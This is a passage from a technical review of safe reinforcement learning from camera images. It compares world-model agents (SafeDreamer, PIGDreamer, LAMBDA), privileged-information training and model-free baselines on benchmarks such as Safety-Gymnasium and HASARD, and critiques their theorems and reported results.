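Newer work replaces the decoder with other training signals. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) trains a world model without a decoder, using an objective that reduces redundancy in the latent representation. It reports performance gains without changing DreamerV3's actor and critic training, but the method has no cost constraint. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) does include constraints. It plans from raw pixels with a model that predicts the next compressed representation rather than the next image, and it adds safety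 margins for the model's errors.

SafeDreamer's ablation is therefore best read as evidence that the latent state needs a training signal richer than reward and cost, such as reconstruction, which worked in SafeDreamer.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to build safe agents around latent world models. In *Nightmare Dreamer*, Oseni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report almost no safety violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks from images alone, and higher performance than model-free baselines. They describe an agent with one actor trained for reward and another for safety, which switches to the safe actor when it predicts a violation from the world model's rollouts. This is a lighter use of the model than SafeDreamer's planner, because the agent uses the rollouts only to choose between two policies.

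*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. It trains these models in an interactive world model that generates video.

A world model doesn't make an agent safe by itself. *RECREG* (2026) compares several ways of adding safety to DreamerV3 on PointGoal1, with five random seeds. Plain DreamerV3 earned a return of 22.2 with a violation rate of 0.056. A Lagrangian version reduced the violation rate to 0.011 and earned 19.1. The paper's own method, which adds a shield that steers the agent back to safety, reduced it to 0.005 and earned 17.3. In this comparison, the agents with fewer violations than DreamerV3 all earned less reward.

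SafeDreamer's success is also less general than its original results suggest. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested it on a wider set of tasks with vector observations. SafeDreamer again kept its cost very low, but its reward was much lower than that of competing methods. It learned nothing with the four-legged Doggo and Ant robots, although model-free algorithms learned those tasks. The Ant failure is partly due to SafeDreamer's implementation, which needs episodes longer than 16 steps, while an Ant episode can end sooner. These results show that a latent world model can be a handicap on some tasks, but because they come from vector observations, they don't refute a claim about images.

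Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, accept that a safe agent with partial observations benefits from a world model, and they build theirs on DreamerV3. But they argue that the agent's own observations are not enough to train it. According to their analysis, an agent that learns only from its observations tends to underestimate future risks, so they propose giving the critics and parts of the world model access to the simulator's true state during training.

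## The view that training should use the true state even when the deployed agent sees only images

A simulator uses the exact position of every hazard to draw the camera frame and calculate the cost. Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer still spend much of their training learning to infer such facts from pixels. PIGDreamer is based on the view that this wastes experience, because only the deployed policy has to work from images and the rest of the training process may as well use the true state. Researchers call data privileged information when the learning algorithm has it during training but the deployed policy does not.

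The argument also applies outside simulators. A robot arm that will work with one cheap camera could train in a laboratory with a motion-capture rig. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of training to learning to tie shoelaces, which people have to watch while they learn but can later do by touch.

### The asymmetric actor-critic

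The best-known way to use privileged information is the asymmetric actor-critic, which *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) introduced for robots with cameras. The deployed robot runs only the actor, so during training the critic can use inputs that the robot will never have.

At each step, the simulator renders a frame from the true state, and the actor chooses an action from the frame. The replay buffer stores both the frame and the state. The critic trains on the stored states, while the actor trains on the frames and learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. Pinto and colleagues used only a reward, but a safety critic can learn in the same way, using Safe SLAC's equation with the true state $s_t$ in place of the inferred latent state $z_t$. Because the critic doesn't need a vision network, it can learn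 much faster, and the actor gets useful corrections earlier.

Pinto and colleagues trained policies in simulation with randomised textures, lighting and camera positions, then ran them on a real robot arm. The asymmetric version succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. The version whose critic also used images failed every time.

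However, the camera in these experiments had a clear view of the whole workspace. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that such images effectively describe the complete state in a bulky format. The results show that giving the critic the state helps when the input is large, but they provide little evidence about hazards that the camera can't see.

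### A hazard behind the robot

Suppose the Point robot faces an empty stretch of floor and can reverse. Reversing incurs a cost of 10 if there is a hazard behind the robot and 0 otherwise. There is a hazard behind it in 20% of the situations that produce this frame. A critic that receives only the frame must predict the same cost for all of them, and the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average, $0.2\times 10=2$.

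| Situation | Actual cost of reversing | Critic with the frame | Critic with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard behind the robot (20%) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Clear floor behind the robot (80%) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The critic that is given only the frame underestimates the dangerous case by 8. Its targets are also noisy, because the same frame sometimes has a target of 10 and sometimes 0. These targets have a standard deviation of 4, so estimating even their average with a standard error of 0.4 takes about 100 examples. The critic that is given the state has the same target every time a situation occurs.

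An actor that receives only the current frame has to behave the same way whether or not there is a hazard behind the robot, so it can't benefit from a critic that distinguishes the two situations. But an actor with a memory can tell them apart if the robot drove past the hazard a moment ago. A critic that receives the true state gives reversing a low value exactly when the actor's memory contains a hazard, so the actor can learn to use that memory. A critic with its own memory could provide the same training signal, but only after learning to keep track of hazards from images.

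Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove a version of this. They consider an agent that compresses its history into an internal state, and they call it aliasing when histories with different implications for the true state end up with the same internal state. For a critic that receives only the internal state, they bound the error by

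$$\varepsilon_{\text{td}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}+\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$$

The first term comes from limited training and shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of updates. The second comes from the limited set of functions the critic can represent, and the third from a mismatch between the situations it trains on and those it uses to estimate later rewards. The aliasing term does not depend on $K$, so further training does not reduce it, but it disappears if the critic also receives the true state.

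The proof covers linear critics and a fixed rule for compressing the history, so it is only suggestive for deep networks. Lambrechts and colleagues also warn that using the state can increase a different error, which arises in fitting the policy gradient.

Replacing the history with the state causes another problem. The state includes the hazard's position but not whether it has ever appeared in the robot's camera. A robot that has recorded the hazard will steer around it, and one that hasn't may reverse into it, yet the critic receives the same state for both. Baisero and Amato show that a critic with only the state is therefore biased in general. They recommend giving it both the history $h$ and the state $s$, because then

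$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big]$$

The critic's estimates average out to the correct value for the history. In tests on eight navigation tasks, the critic given only the state was competitive on just one. The critic given both the state and the history was among the best on all eight, and it alone solved two tasks in which the agent first had to find out which way to go.

### PIGDreamer's formal model and what it proves

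Huang and colleagues (a different Huang from SafeDreamer's first author) base PIGDreamer on a formal model they call an asymmetric constrained partially observable Markov decision process (ACPOMDP).

Let $b(s)$ be the agent's belief, meaning the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done. In the ordinary partially observable model, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V_{\text{sym}}(b)=\max_a\Big[R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_x \Pr(x\mid b,a)\,V_{\text{sym}}(b^{a,x})\Big]$$

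where $x$ is the next observation and $b^{a,x}$ is the updated belief. The ACPOMDP instead works out the value of every state as if the agent could observe it, and then averages over the belief:

$$V_{\text{asym}}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,V^*(s),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

One advantage is that $V_{\text{asym}}$ is much simpler to represent. An exact solution to the ordinary problem is a set of vectors, and each further planning step can turn $n$ vectors into as many as $|A|\,n^{|X|}$, where $|A|$ and $|X|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, 2 vectors can become 8, then 128, then 32,768. The asymmetric version needs only one number per state. Huang and colleagues conclude that the critic needs fewer updates.

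Their main theorem is that $V_{\text{asym}}(b)\ge V_{\text{sym}}(b)$ for every belief $b$. They take this to mean that privileged information leads to better policies and that agents without it underestimate future costs.

The inequality is right, but neither conclusion follows from it. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot receives a reward of 10 for choosing the clear side and 0 for the other. Then $V_{\text{asym}}$ is 10, the average reward for a robot that can locate the hazard, and $V_{\text{sym}}$ is 5. No training method can bring the average to 10 for a robot that has to guess.

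The conclusion about cost is also flawed because the proof maximizes cost over actions, as if cost were reward, and so compares the highest costs an agent could incur. An agent trying to avoid the hazard would minimize cost instead, which reverses the inequality. If the wrong side costs 10, the expected cost is 0 with the state and 5 without it, so the calculation with the state underestimates the risk. For any fixed policy, Baisero and Amato's identity implies that the two calculations agree on average.

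Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, in *Reinformed Dreamer*, a 2026 workshop paper, likewise write that asymmetric world models still lack a detailed theoretical justification. PIGDreamer's algorithm, however, does not depend on the theorem. Its critics estimate the returns of the actual actor and receive both a summary of the image history and the privileged information, much as Baisero and Amato recommend.

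### Two world models trained together

PIGDreamer trains two world models at once, a "naive" model that learns from camera frames and a privileged model that learns from a vector of facts from the simulator. Huang and colleagues choose the facts separately for each task. For a flying robot, the vector includes the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, the robot's velocity, acceleration and orientation, and its last three actions.

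To get some of this information into the naive model, PIGDreamer also infers an "oracle" latent state $s^*$ from the frame and the privileged vector together. An alignment loss then reduces the difference between $s^*$ and the naive latent state $s^-$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\alpha\,D_{KL}\big(s^*\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(s^-)\big)+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(s^*)\,\|\,s^-\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the enclosed term as a constant. The $\beta$ term moves the naive state towards the oracle state, and the $\alpha$ term moves the oracle state towards the naive state. The naive model can reduce the loss by keeping a hazard in memory after it has left the frame, but if the hazard has never been in the frame, the model can at best represent how likely it is.

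An earlier method, Informed Dreamer, reconstructs the privileged information directly from the image-based latent state. PIGDreamer instead reconstructs it from the oracle state. Huang and colleagues consider this approach more robust when the privileged information contains far more than the images show.

As in SafeDreamer's background version, the actor and critics learn from 15-step imagined rollouts. At each step, the actor chooses an action from the naive state alone, and both world models use this action to predict their next states. The reward and cost predictors and the critics can use privileged information. A variant of the Lagrangian method enforces the cost limit. After training, the robot keeps only the naive world model and the actor.

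### PIGDreamer's results

The main experiments used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks: PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and RacecarGoal1. The agents received 64 by 64 colour frames and trained for 4 million environment steps with an action repeat of 4 and a cost limit of 2. Huang and colleagues ran each agent three times per task. PIGDreamer earned more reward than SafeDreamer overall and kept its cost close to zero. LAMBDA earned about as much reward as PIGDreamer but exceeded the cost limit, and Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1 and RacecarGoal1. The researchers doubled the action repeat for LAMBDA and Safe SLAC but left most of their other settings unchanged, which may have put these two agents at a disadvantage.

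The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's tables report different results for PIGDreamer. On RacecarGoal1, it has a reward of 18.2 and a cost of 6.8 in the comparison with model-free methods, but a reward of 10.99 and a cost of 1.17 in the one with a distilled policy. The comparison with model-free methods is also hard to interpret because those methods had a cost limit of 25.

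Huang and colleagues also tested PIGDreamer on three tasks from another benchmark, Guard, two with an ant-like robot and one with a humanoid. The other privileged methods were Informed Dreamer, a distilled policy (one that learned to imitate a privileged agent) and Scaffolder, Hu and colleagues' method, which uses privileged information in its world model, critics and reward estimator. All three had a Lagrangian method added. These are averages over the three tasks:

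| Method | Privileged information in training | Reward | Cost | Training time relative to SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | No | 4.52 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| Distilled policy | Yes | 1.08 | 11.87 | 1.43 |
| Informed Dreamer | Yes | 3.27 | 4.43 | 1.10 |
| Scaffolder | Yes | 3.38 | 4.67 | 1.69 |
| PIGDreamer | Yes | 10.68 | 4.59 | 1.28 |

PIGDreamer's reward is 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, but its cost is also slightly higher. Nearly two thirds of the gain comes from one of the ant tasks, where reward rose from 2.54 to 14.18. On the humanoid task, every method's cost was above 10. The other three privileged methods had lower rewards than SafeDreamer, which had no privileged information, so access to the true state evidently doesn't help unless the algorithm uses it well.

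In an ablation on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, PIGDreamer with privileged critics but no alignment loss was only marginally better than a version with no privileged information. This fits poorly with the usual argument for asymmetric critics. Most of the benefit seems to come from using the true state to teach the naive model what to represent, much as SafeDreamer uses reconstruction.

Privileged information did not help on PointButton1, the task with moving obstacles. The agent did no better even when Huang and colleagues gave it the privileged information directly, so the information they chose was probably not useful for that task.

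These results add to the case for world models. PIGDreamer uses two world models during training and keeps one after deployment, so its success can't show that the true state makes a world model unnecessary. The final scores show that PIGDreamer usually achieved more than SafeDreamer in the same number of steps, but not how many steps privileged information saves.

### Teachers with information that students lack

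The distilled policy in the Guard experiments comes from teacher-student training, in which a teacher first learns from the true state and a student then learns to imitate it from images. The advantage is that the teacher's problem is much easier and the student gets a recommended action for every frame. But the teacher may act on facts that the student can't observe. In the example with the hazard behind the robot, the teacher reverses only when the floor is clear. The student gets the same frame in both cases, so it learns to reverse about 80% of the time, whether or not the hazard is there. The student also doesn't learn to look around, because the teacher never has to.

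Pinto and colleagues found that an imitating policy learned faster at first but levelled off below the asymmetric actor-critic. In PIGDreamer's Safety-Gymnasium tests, the distilled policy had a higher cost than PIGDreamer on all five tasks. On PointPush1, its cost was 12.37, compared with 1.15 for PIGDreamer.

An asymmetric critic avoids direct imitation but doesn't guarantee sample efficiency. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, that the number of samples the basic asymmetric actor-critic needs can grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size.

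There are several ways to reduce the mismatch between teacher and student. *Guided Policy Optimization Under Partial Observability* trains them together and keeps the teacher's behaviour close to what the student can reproduce. In theory, the student is guaranteed to be able to do about as well as with direct reinforcement learning, so any advantage would have to come from faster learning. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found that the choice between distillation and ordinary reinforcement learning depends on how random the environment's underlying dynamics are. They also found that a teacher trained with extra motor noise can be better to imitate. This may be because such a teacher has to leave more room for error, which also suits a student unsure where the obstacles are.

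The student can also learn from the teacher's experience without copying its actions. In *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot under constraints, a privileged policy generates 2 million samples, including its constraint violations. A second policy then learns from depth images by reinforcement learning, using these samples alongside its own experience, so it can learn from some violations without repeating them. In *PriPG-RL* (2026), by Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, the teacher is a planner with privileged state information and an approximate model of the dynamics. They report better sample efficiency and final performance, and deployed the resulting policy on a real four-legged robot among obstacles.

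### When the true state is unavailable

On real hardware, the true state may be unknown even during training. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem by proving that a critic can use any signal that depends on the state and still give unbiased policy gradients. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state. A laboratory might therefore need only a few extra sensors, such as one that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle.

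The more common answer is to train in simulation and transfer the policy, as Pinto and colleagues did. This works if the simulator is realistic enough, but it weakens the safety argument for saving samples, because simulated collisions don't hurt anyone. Privileged information is easiest to get where mistakes are harmless, but it would be most valuable on a real robot that has to keep learning outside the laboratory, where there may be no motion-capture rig to provide it.

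## The view that a world model is helpful but not necessary

SafeDreamer and PIGDreamer both learn to predict their environment. A third view is that a world model may reduce the experience an agent needs, but a model-free agent with a good vision network and enough training can also learn to act safely from images. The evidence comes partly from reinforcement learning without safety constraints, where image-based model-free agents have nearly matched state-based ones on many tasks, and partly from a safety benchmark in which model-free agents train for hundreds of millions of steps.

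### Nearly matching state observations

The usual benchmark without safety constraints is the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies ranging from a pole on a cart to a humanoid. The maximum reward per episode is 1,000. Agents that learned a world model or reconstructed frames performed best on its image tasks until *CURL* (2020) reported better data efficiency without doing either.

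CURL adds a contrastive learning task to the training of its vision network. As *BarlowRL* (2023) describes contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar outputs for a matching pair of inputs and different outputs for non-matching pairs from the same batch. In CURL, a matching pair is two random crops of the same observation. To match them, the network must represent what distinguishes that observation from others, but it doesn't have to reconstruct a frame or predict the next one.

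Two other papers left out this exercise as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, which randomly alters the training images and leaves the underlying algorithm unchanged. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) developed a closely related method, DrQ, and examined why it works.

### Why shifting an image helps the critic

Kostrikov and colleagues started from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free method that stores its experience in a buffer and reuses it. They tested it with five vision networks of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger networks did worse, which is a sign of overfitting. When experience is limited, the buffer holds only 10,000 to 100,000 steps from a few hundred episodes, and a large network can memorise them. The critic then estimates values accurately for the exact frames in the buffer but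 poorly for frames that differ slightly. These errors spread because the critic's estimate for the next frame is part of its own training target and the actor learns from the critic.

The main remedy is very simple:

1. Each time the algorithm draws an 84 by 84 frame from the buffer, it adds a border of 4 pixels on every side by repeating the edge pixels.
2. It cuts a random 84 by 84 window out of the enlarged frame. The window has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions, so the picture moves by up to 4 pixels in each direction.
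3. The critic trains on the shifted frame with the original action and reward.

A small shift of the whole picture should not change the value of any action, so

$$Q(s,a)=Q(f(s,\nu),a)$$

where $f$ is the shift and $\nu$ its random size and direction. A critic that relies on exact pixel positions violates this rule, and training corrects it. One that responds to the angle between a leg and the body already satisfies it.

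DrQ also averages the critic's target over $K$ shifted copies of the next frame:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q\big(f(s',\nu_k),a'_k\big)$$

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the critic outputs 48 and 56 for two shifted copies of the next frame. Using one copy would give a target of 48.5 or 56.4, depending on the shift, while averaging over both gives 52.5. If the errors in the two copies are independent, averaging halves their variance. DrQ uses two copies of the next frame and two of the current one. With one copy of each, it is essentially RAD. Once Kostrikov and colleagues added random shifts, all five vision networks performed about equally well.

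They compared DrQ with other agents on six tasks, using ten random seeds. PlaNet is an agent with a world model. Averaged over the six tasks, the scores are:

| Environment steps | DrQ, images | CURL, images | PlaNet, images | SAC, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 688 | 552 | 384 | 699 |
| 500,000 | 882 | 834 | 680 | 915 |

DrQ reached over 98% of the state-based average after 100,000 steps and 96% after 500,000. At 500,000 steps it also scored higher than SLAC, the basis of Safe SLAC, on all four tasks for which SLAC had results, though by only 4 points on one of them.

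The gap between images and state was much larger on some tasks than on average. On Reacher Easy, the agents scored 601 from images and 919 from state after 100,000 steps. On Finger Spin, the image-based agent scored higher, 901 to 672, although a picture can't contain more information about the task than the simulator's variables. The state-based agent's score was evidently not a true upper limit, perhaps because that agent had no comparable regularisation.

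### Harder bodies and newer methods

*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) introduced DrQ-v2, which keeps the random shifts but replaces SAC with DDPG, an older actor-critic algorithm. DrQ-v2 became the standard model-free baseline for images.

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares states and images much more broadly. They ran most of their agents on the same 28 tasks with both kinds of observation, for a million environment steps and with ten seeds. Their agent, MR.Q, is only partly model-free in the sense used here. Its encoder learns by predicting the reward and its own next output, but the agent never plans or trains in imagined rollouts.

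| Agent | Use of prediction | Average score, state | Average score, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | Trains the encoder | 835 | 602 |
| TD-MPC2 | World model, used for planning | 783 | 492 |
| DreamerV3 | World model, used for imagined rollouts | 530 | 463 |
| DrQ-v2 | None | Not tested | 510 |
| PPO | None | 254 | 110 |

DrQ-v2 scored higher from images than DreamerV3, which SafeDreamer and PIGDreamer build on, and slightly higher than TD-MPC2. This is strong evidence that learning from images does not require a world model in tasks without safety constraints.

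MR.Q's results are weaker evidence that images can match states. MR.Q averaged 234 points less from images across 28 tasks, and seven tasks with a dog (38 controls) or a humanoid (24 controls) account for 71% of that loss. It scored 967 from states and 216 from images on making the dog stand, and it scored no higher than 7 from images on any humanoid task. On the other 21 tasks, it averaged 873 from states and 782 from images. DreamerV3's smaller gap is misleading because it failed on the dog and humanoid tasks even from states.

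Safety Gym's Point robot has only two controls, so the easier tasks better indicate what it could learn from images. Doggo has as many controls as the suite's quadruped, whose running score fell from 947 to 498.

Fujimoto and colleagues also removed MR.Q's predictive training and let the encoder learn from the critic alone. The average score fell by about 70 points with images and 190 with states. By the argument for world models, the drop should be larger with images, where prediction is supposed to help most. But MR.Q already scored close to zero on several image tasks, so its scores there had little room to fall.

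In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) strengthen the predictive training of representations. They prove that a small distance between the predicted and actual representations doesn't guarantee that the two share much information. A representation could therefore be easy to predict and still leave out a hazard.

*V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improves the network instead and uses no predictive loss. It combines SAC and random shifts with extra normalisation, a penalty on large weights and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. On 29 image-based tasks, using the same settings throughout, it matched or outperformed MR.Q, TD-MPC2 and several other agents. A million steps took about 4.8 hours on one consumer graphics card.

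V-Simba also solved or nearly solved three sparse-reward tasks with a robot hand within a million steps. Earlier methods had often needed more than five million steps, along with direct readings of the robot's state. However, V-Simba did not fully master the dog and humanoid tasks. Kim and colleagues think closing the remaining gap between learning from images and learning from state observations will take better algorithms as well as better networks.

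### HASARD: 500 million steps with a cost

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark built with ViZDoom, a research platform that uses the engine of the video game Doom. Its six tasks each have three difficulty levels. The agent receives a first-person colour image with a 90-degree field of view, scaled down to 128 by 72 pixels. An episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of game time.

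All the main agents use PPO with a convolutional encoder and a recurrent layer, so they have a memory but no world model. One ignores cost and another, PPOCost, subtracts it from the reward. The remaining four are constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID. PPOPID adjusts its multiplier according to the current overspending and how fast it is changing, as well as the accumulated overspending that drives the ordinary update. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with five seeds. The Level 1 results, with a human player for comparison, were:

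| Task | What adds cost | PPO reward / cost | PPOPID reward / cost | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden: deliver weapons | Carrying too much | 9.68 / 109.30 | 8.99 / 49.79 | 18.60 |
| Volcanic Venture: gather items | Standing on lava | 51.64 / 172.93 | 45.23 / 50.53 | 57.12 |
| Remedy Rush: collect health items | Taking harmful items | 50.78 / 52.44 | 38.19 / 4.90 | 51.04 |
| Collateral Damage: shoot moving targets | Harming neutral units | 78.61 / 41.06 | 43.27 / 5.03 | 42.33 |
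| Precipice Plunge: descend a cave | Fall damage | 243.42 / 475.62 | 231.53 / 43.91 | 243.09 |
| Detonator's Dilemma: blow up barrels | Harming neutral units or itself | 29.67 / 14.28 | 26.51 / 5.25 | 31.54 |

PPOPID kept 55% to 95% of the unconstrained reward and cut the cost by 54% to 91%. The budget appears from the results to be about 50 on three tasks and 5 on the other three, so PPOPID finished within it or very slightly above. PPO-Lagrangian also stayed close to the budget but usually earned less reward. A world model is therefore not strictly necessary, because a model-free agent can learn from pixels to keep its average cost near a set limit.

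The agents were much less successful on the hardest level. PPOPID still stayed near or below the budget, but the human player earned more reward on all six tasks, and more than three times as much on Armament Burden. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten episodes per environment and the human had more controls.

Some of the failures had little to do with vision. On the harder levels of Remedy Rush, the lights go out periodically, and the agent can pick up night-vision goggles. None of the methods learned to look for the goggles first. They also didn't learn to push barrels away from bystanders before shooting them. Both strategies delay reward for a long time, so a 15-step imagined rollout like SafeDreamer's would probably be too short to show their benefits by itself.

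Training on easier levels first can evidently save an agent a lot of experience even when it has no world model. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOPID for 100 million steps on each level of Remedy Rush and compared it with an agent that spent all 300 million on Level 3. The reward on Level 3 was 18.82 with the easier levels and 6.65 without them, and the cost was below 5 in both cases.

### Simplified images

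HASARD has no state-vector version, but two experiments made its images easier to interpret. In the first, the simulator coloured each pixel by the type of object it belonged to, so all walls were one colour and each kind of weapon had its own. With these images, PPOPID earned 21% more reward on Level 2 of Armament Burden at a similar cost.

In the second experiment, the agent received the true distance of every pixel along with the colour image. This raised reward by 34% on Level 2 of Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to judge how far it would fall. The agent was trained with unconstrained PPO, so the result is not direct evidence about safety.

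These agents apparently still had difficulty recognising objects and judging distances, even after very long training runs. A world model might help with both, but so might a better vision network like V-Simba. Each experiment covers a single task, and neither reveals objects outside the camera's view.

### When steps are cheap

Defenders of model-free methods can reasonably argue that 500 million steps is not too many if training is fast. HASARD processed about 54,000 steps per second in a speed test, and Tomilin and colleagues report that a full run took roughly two hours on a server with one high-end graphics card. LAMBDA needed more than 13 hours for a million steps on PointGoal1. The tasks and hardware differ, but for a researcher who wants a finished policy soon, the method that needs more data can easily be the better choice.

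This argument depends on how fast the simulator runs. Safety-Gymnasium ran at only 180 steps per second on the same hardware, partly because its training software ran fewer environments in parallel. At that speed, 500 million steps would take 32 days. Doom's graphics also take unusually little compute to render. Kim and colleagues point out that high-resolution images of complex object interactions still take a lot of compute to render and are difficult to produce in parallel.

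The argument fails when the steps take place on real hardware. HASARD's game runs at 35 steps per second in real time, so 500 million steps would take 165 days of nonstop operation, compared with 8 hours for a million. Those 500 million steps would make up about 238,000 one-minute episodes. With a budget of 5 harmed bystanders per episode, an agent that used its full budget in every episode would harm about 1.2 million bystanders.

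Transferring a policy from simulation avoids this problem, but simulators realistic enough for that tend to be slower. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent excelling in HASARD would be nowhere near capable of driving a car or assisting a person.

### Does the result carry over to a rare cost?

Matching state observations on reward doesn't guarantee matching them on cost. Random shifts should help a safety critic in the same way as an ordinary one, because moving the picture by a few pixels doesn't change whether an action leads to a collision. They may help more, since a critic with only a few collisions to learn from is especially likely to memorise them. But 81 shifted copies of one collision all show it from the same angle, so the critic can't learn from them what a hazard looks like from another side.

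Shifts may also make the distance to a hazard harder to estimate. Suppose a camera 20 centimetres above the floor has a 90-degree view and produces 84 by 84 frames. The edge of a hazard half a metre away appears about 17 pixels below the horizon. A 4-pixel shift up or down puts that edge where it would normally appear for a hazard 66 or 40 centimetres away. The horizon moves too, so a network can learn to correct for the shift, but this correction matters more for braking in time than for heading towards a goal.

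Memory is another difference. DrQ and V-Simba stack a few consecutive frames, which shows how fast things are moving. This works well in the DeepMind Control Suite, where the camera films the body from outside, but it doesn't help with a hazard that left a robot's own field of view several seconds ago. Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q can't handle environments that require such memory.

A vision network pretrained on other images would reduce how much the agent has to learn from reward and cost. Kostrikov and colleagues note that such pretraining is highly effective when large unlabelled datasets are available. But a safe agent would also need the network's features to distinguish hazards from harmless surroundings, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may not detect a circle painted on a floor.

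HASARD only partly tests whether agents can learn a rare cost, because many of its costs are common. Lava covers 60% of the floor on Level 1 of Volcanic Venture, and unconstrained PPO picks up 52 harmful items per episode in Remedy Rush. The agents therefore get plenty of examples of these hazards, at least until they learn to avoid them.

The agents did much worse when Tomilin and colleagues set the budget to zero and made each violation end the episode or wipe out the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward on five of the six Level 1 tasks. On the sixth, Precipice Plunge, it learned to climb down almost without injury and earned 194, compared with 38 for unconstrained PPO. The researchers attribute the failures to penalties so severe that the agents stopped exploring and learned to do nothing.

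Model-free methods did poorly on pixels in CRAX, also led by Tomilin, which counts against the view, but PPO is a weak representative of model-free learning when steps are limited. In Fujimoto and colleagues' image tests, PPO averaged 110 and DrQ-v2 averaged 510 after the same number of steps. A better test would give DrQ-v2 or V-Simba a memory and a Lagrange multiplier and train it on SafeDreamer's image tasks for the same 2 million steps. This agent would probably come close to SafeDreamer when the robot is simple, the collision budget is generous and hazards mostly stay in view. With a budget near zero, it would have few collisions to learn from and no prediction task to learn from instead, so a world model would probably still have a clear advantage.

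## How much more data do images need?

LAMBDA's results seem to contradict the expectation that an agent with a camera should need more experience than one that receives the distance to every hazard. LAMBDA trained on images for 1 million environment steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, and for 2 million on PointButton1, PointPush1 and DoggoGoal1. As and colleagues compared it with three model-free methods that received state observations with pseudo-lidar, and LAMBDA had the highest average reward on SG6.

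### An image-based agent ahead of state-based ones

The scores below are rewards divided by the reward of unconstrained PPO on the same task. The last row is recalculated without DoggoGoal1.

| Task | LAMBDA, images | CPO, state | TRPO-Lagrangian, state | PPO-Lagrangian, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.077 | 0.898 | 0.510 | 0.240 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.902 | 0.306 | 0.119 | 0.090 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.284 | 1.579 | 0.501 | 0.255 |
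| PointPush1 | 0.203 | 1.606 | 0.714 | 0.185 |
| PointButton1 | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.058 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.400 | −0.723 | −1.257 | −0.891 |
| Average of all six | 1.526 | 0.697 | 0.111 | −0.011 |
| Average without DoggoGoal1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

DoggoGoal1 distorts LAMBDA's average, and without it, CPO's average is higher. But CPO exceeded the cost budget on all six tasks, and on the five without Doggo its excess cost was about a third of unconstrained PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget or close to it on those five tasks, but earned only about half as much reward as LAMBDA. So LAMBDA beat the state-based agents that stayed roughly within the budget, with or without DoggoGoal1.

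LAMBDA's result on DoggoGoal1 is still surprising because LAMBDA learned to walk from camera frames that contain no information about the robot's joint angles.

It is less clear how much experience the baselines had. As and colleagues write that they recorded the results of all methods after the same 1 or 2 million steps, but their learning curves compare LAMBDA with the baselines' results after 10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1, the amounts Ray and colleagues used. The scores in the table look like those of the short runs. TRPO-Lagrangian averages 0.111 in the table but 0.565 in Ray and colleagues' results, and all three baselines have negative rewards on DoggoGoal1, as one would expect from a four-legged robot with very little training.

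The longer runs had 5 to 50 times as many steps as LAMBDA's, depending on the task. The agents may have needed far fewer, so As and colleagues also counted the steps each baseline took to reach LAMBDA's final reward. On most tasks, the baselines needed substantially more steps than LAMBDA. The exception was PointPush1, where the box blocks the camera's view and the baselines did better. The count may understate LAMBDA's advantage, because LAMBDA may have reached its final reward well before the end of training.

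With Safety Gym's default of ten physics steps of 0.002 seconds per environment step, a real Point robot would need about five and a half hours for a million environment steps and more than two days for ten times as many. As and colleagues estimate about 30 minutes for a million steps, but they seem to have counted only one physics step per environment step.

### Two differences in one comparison

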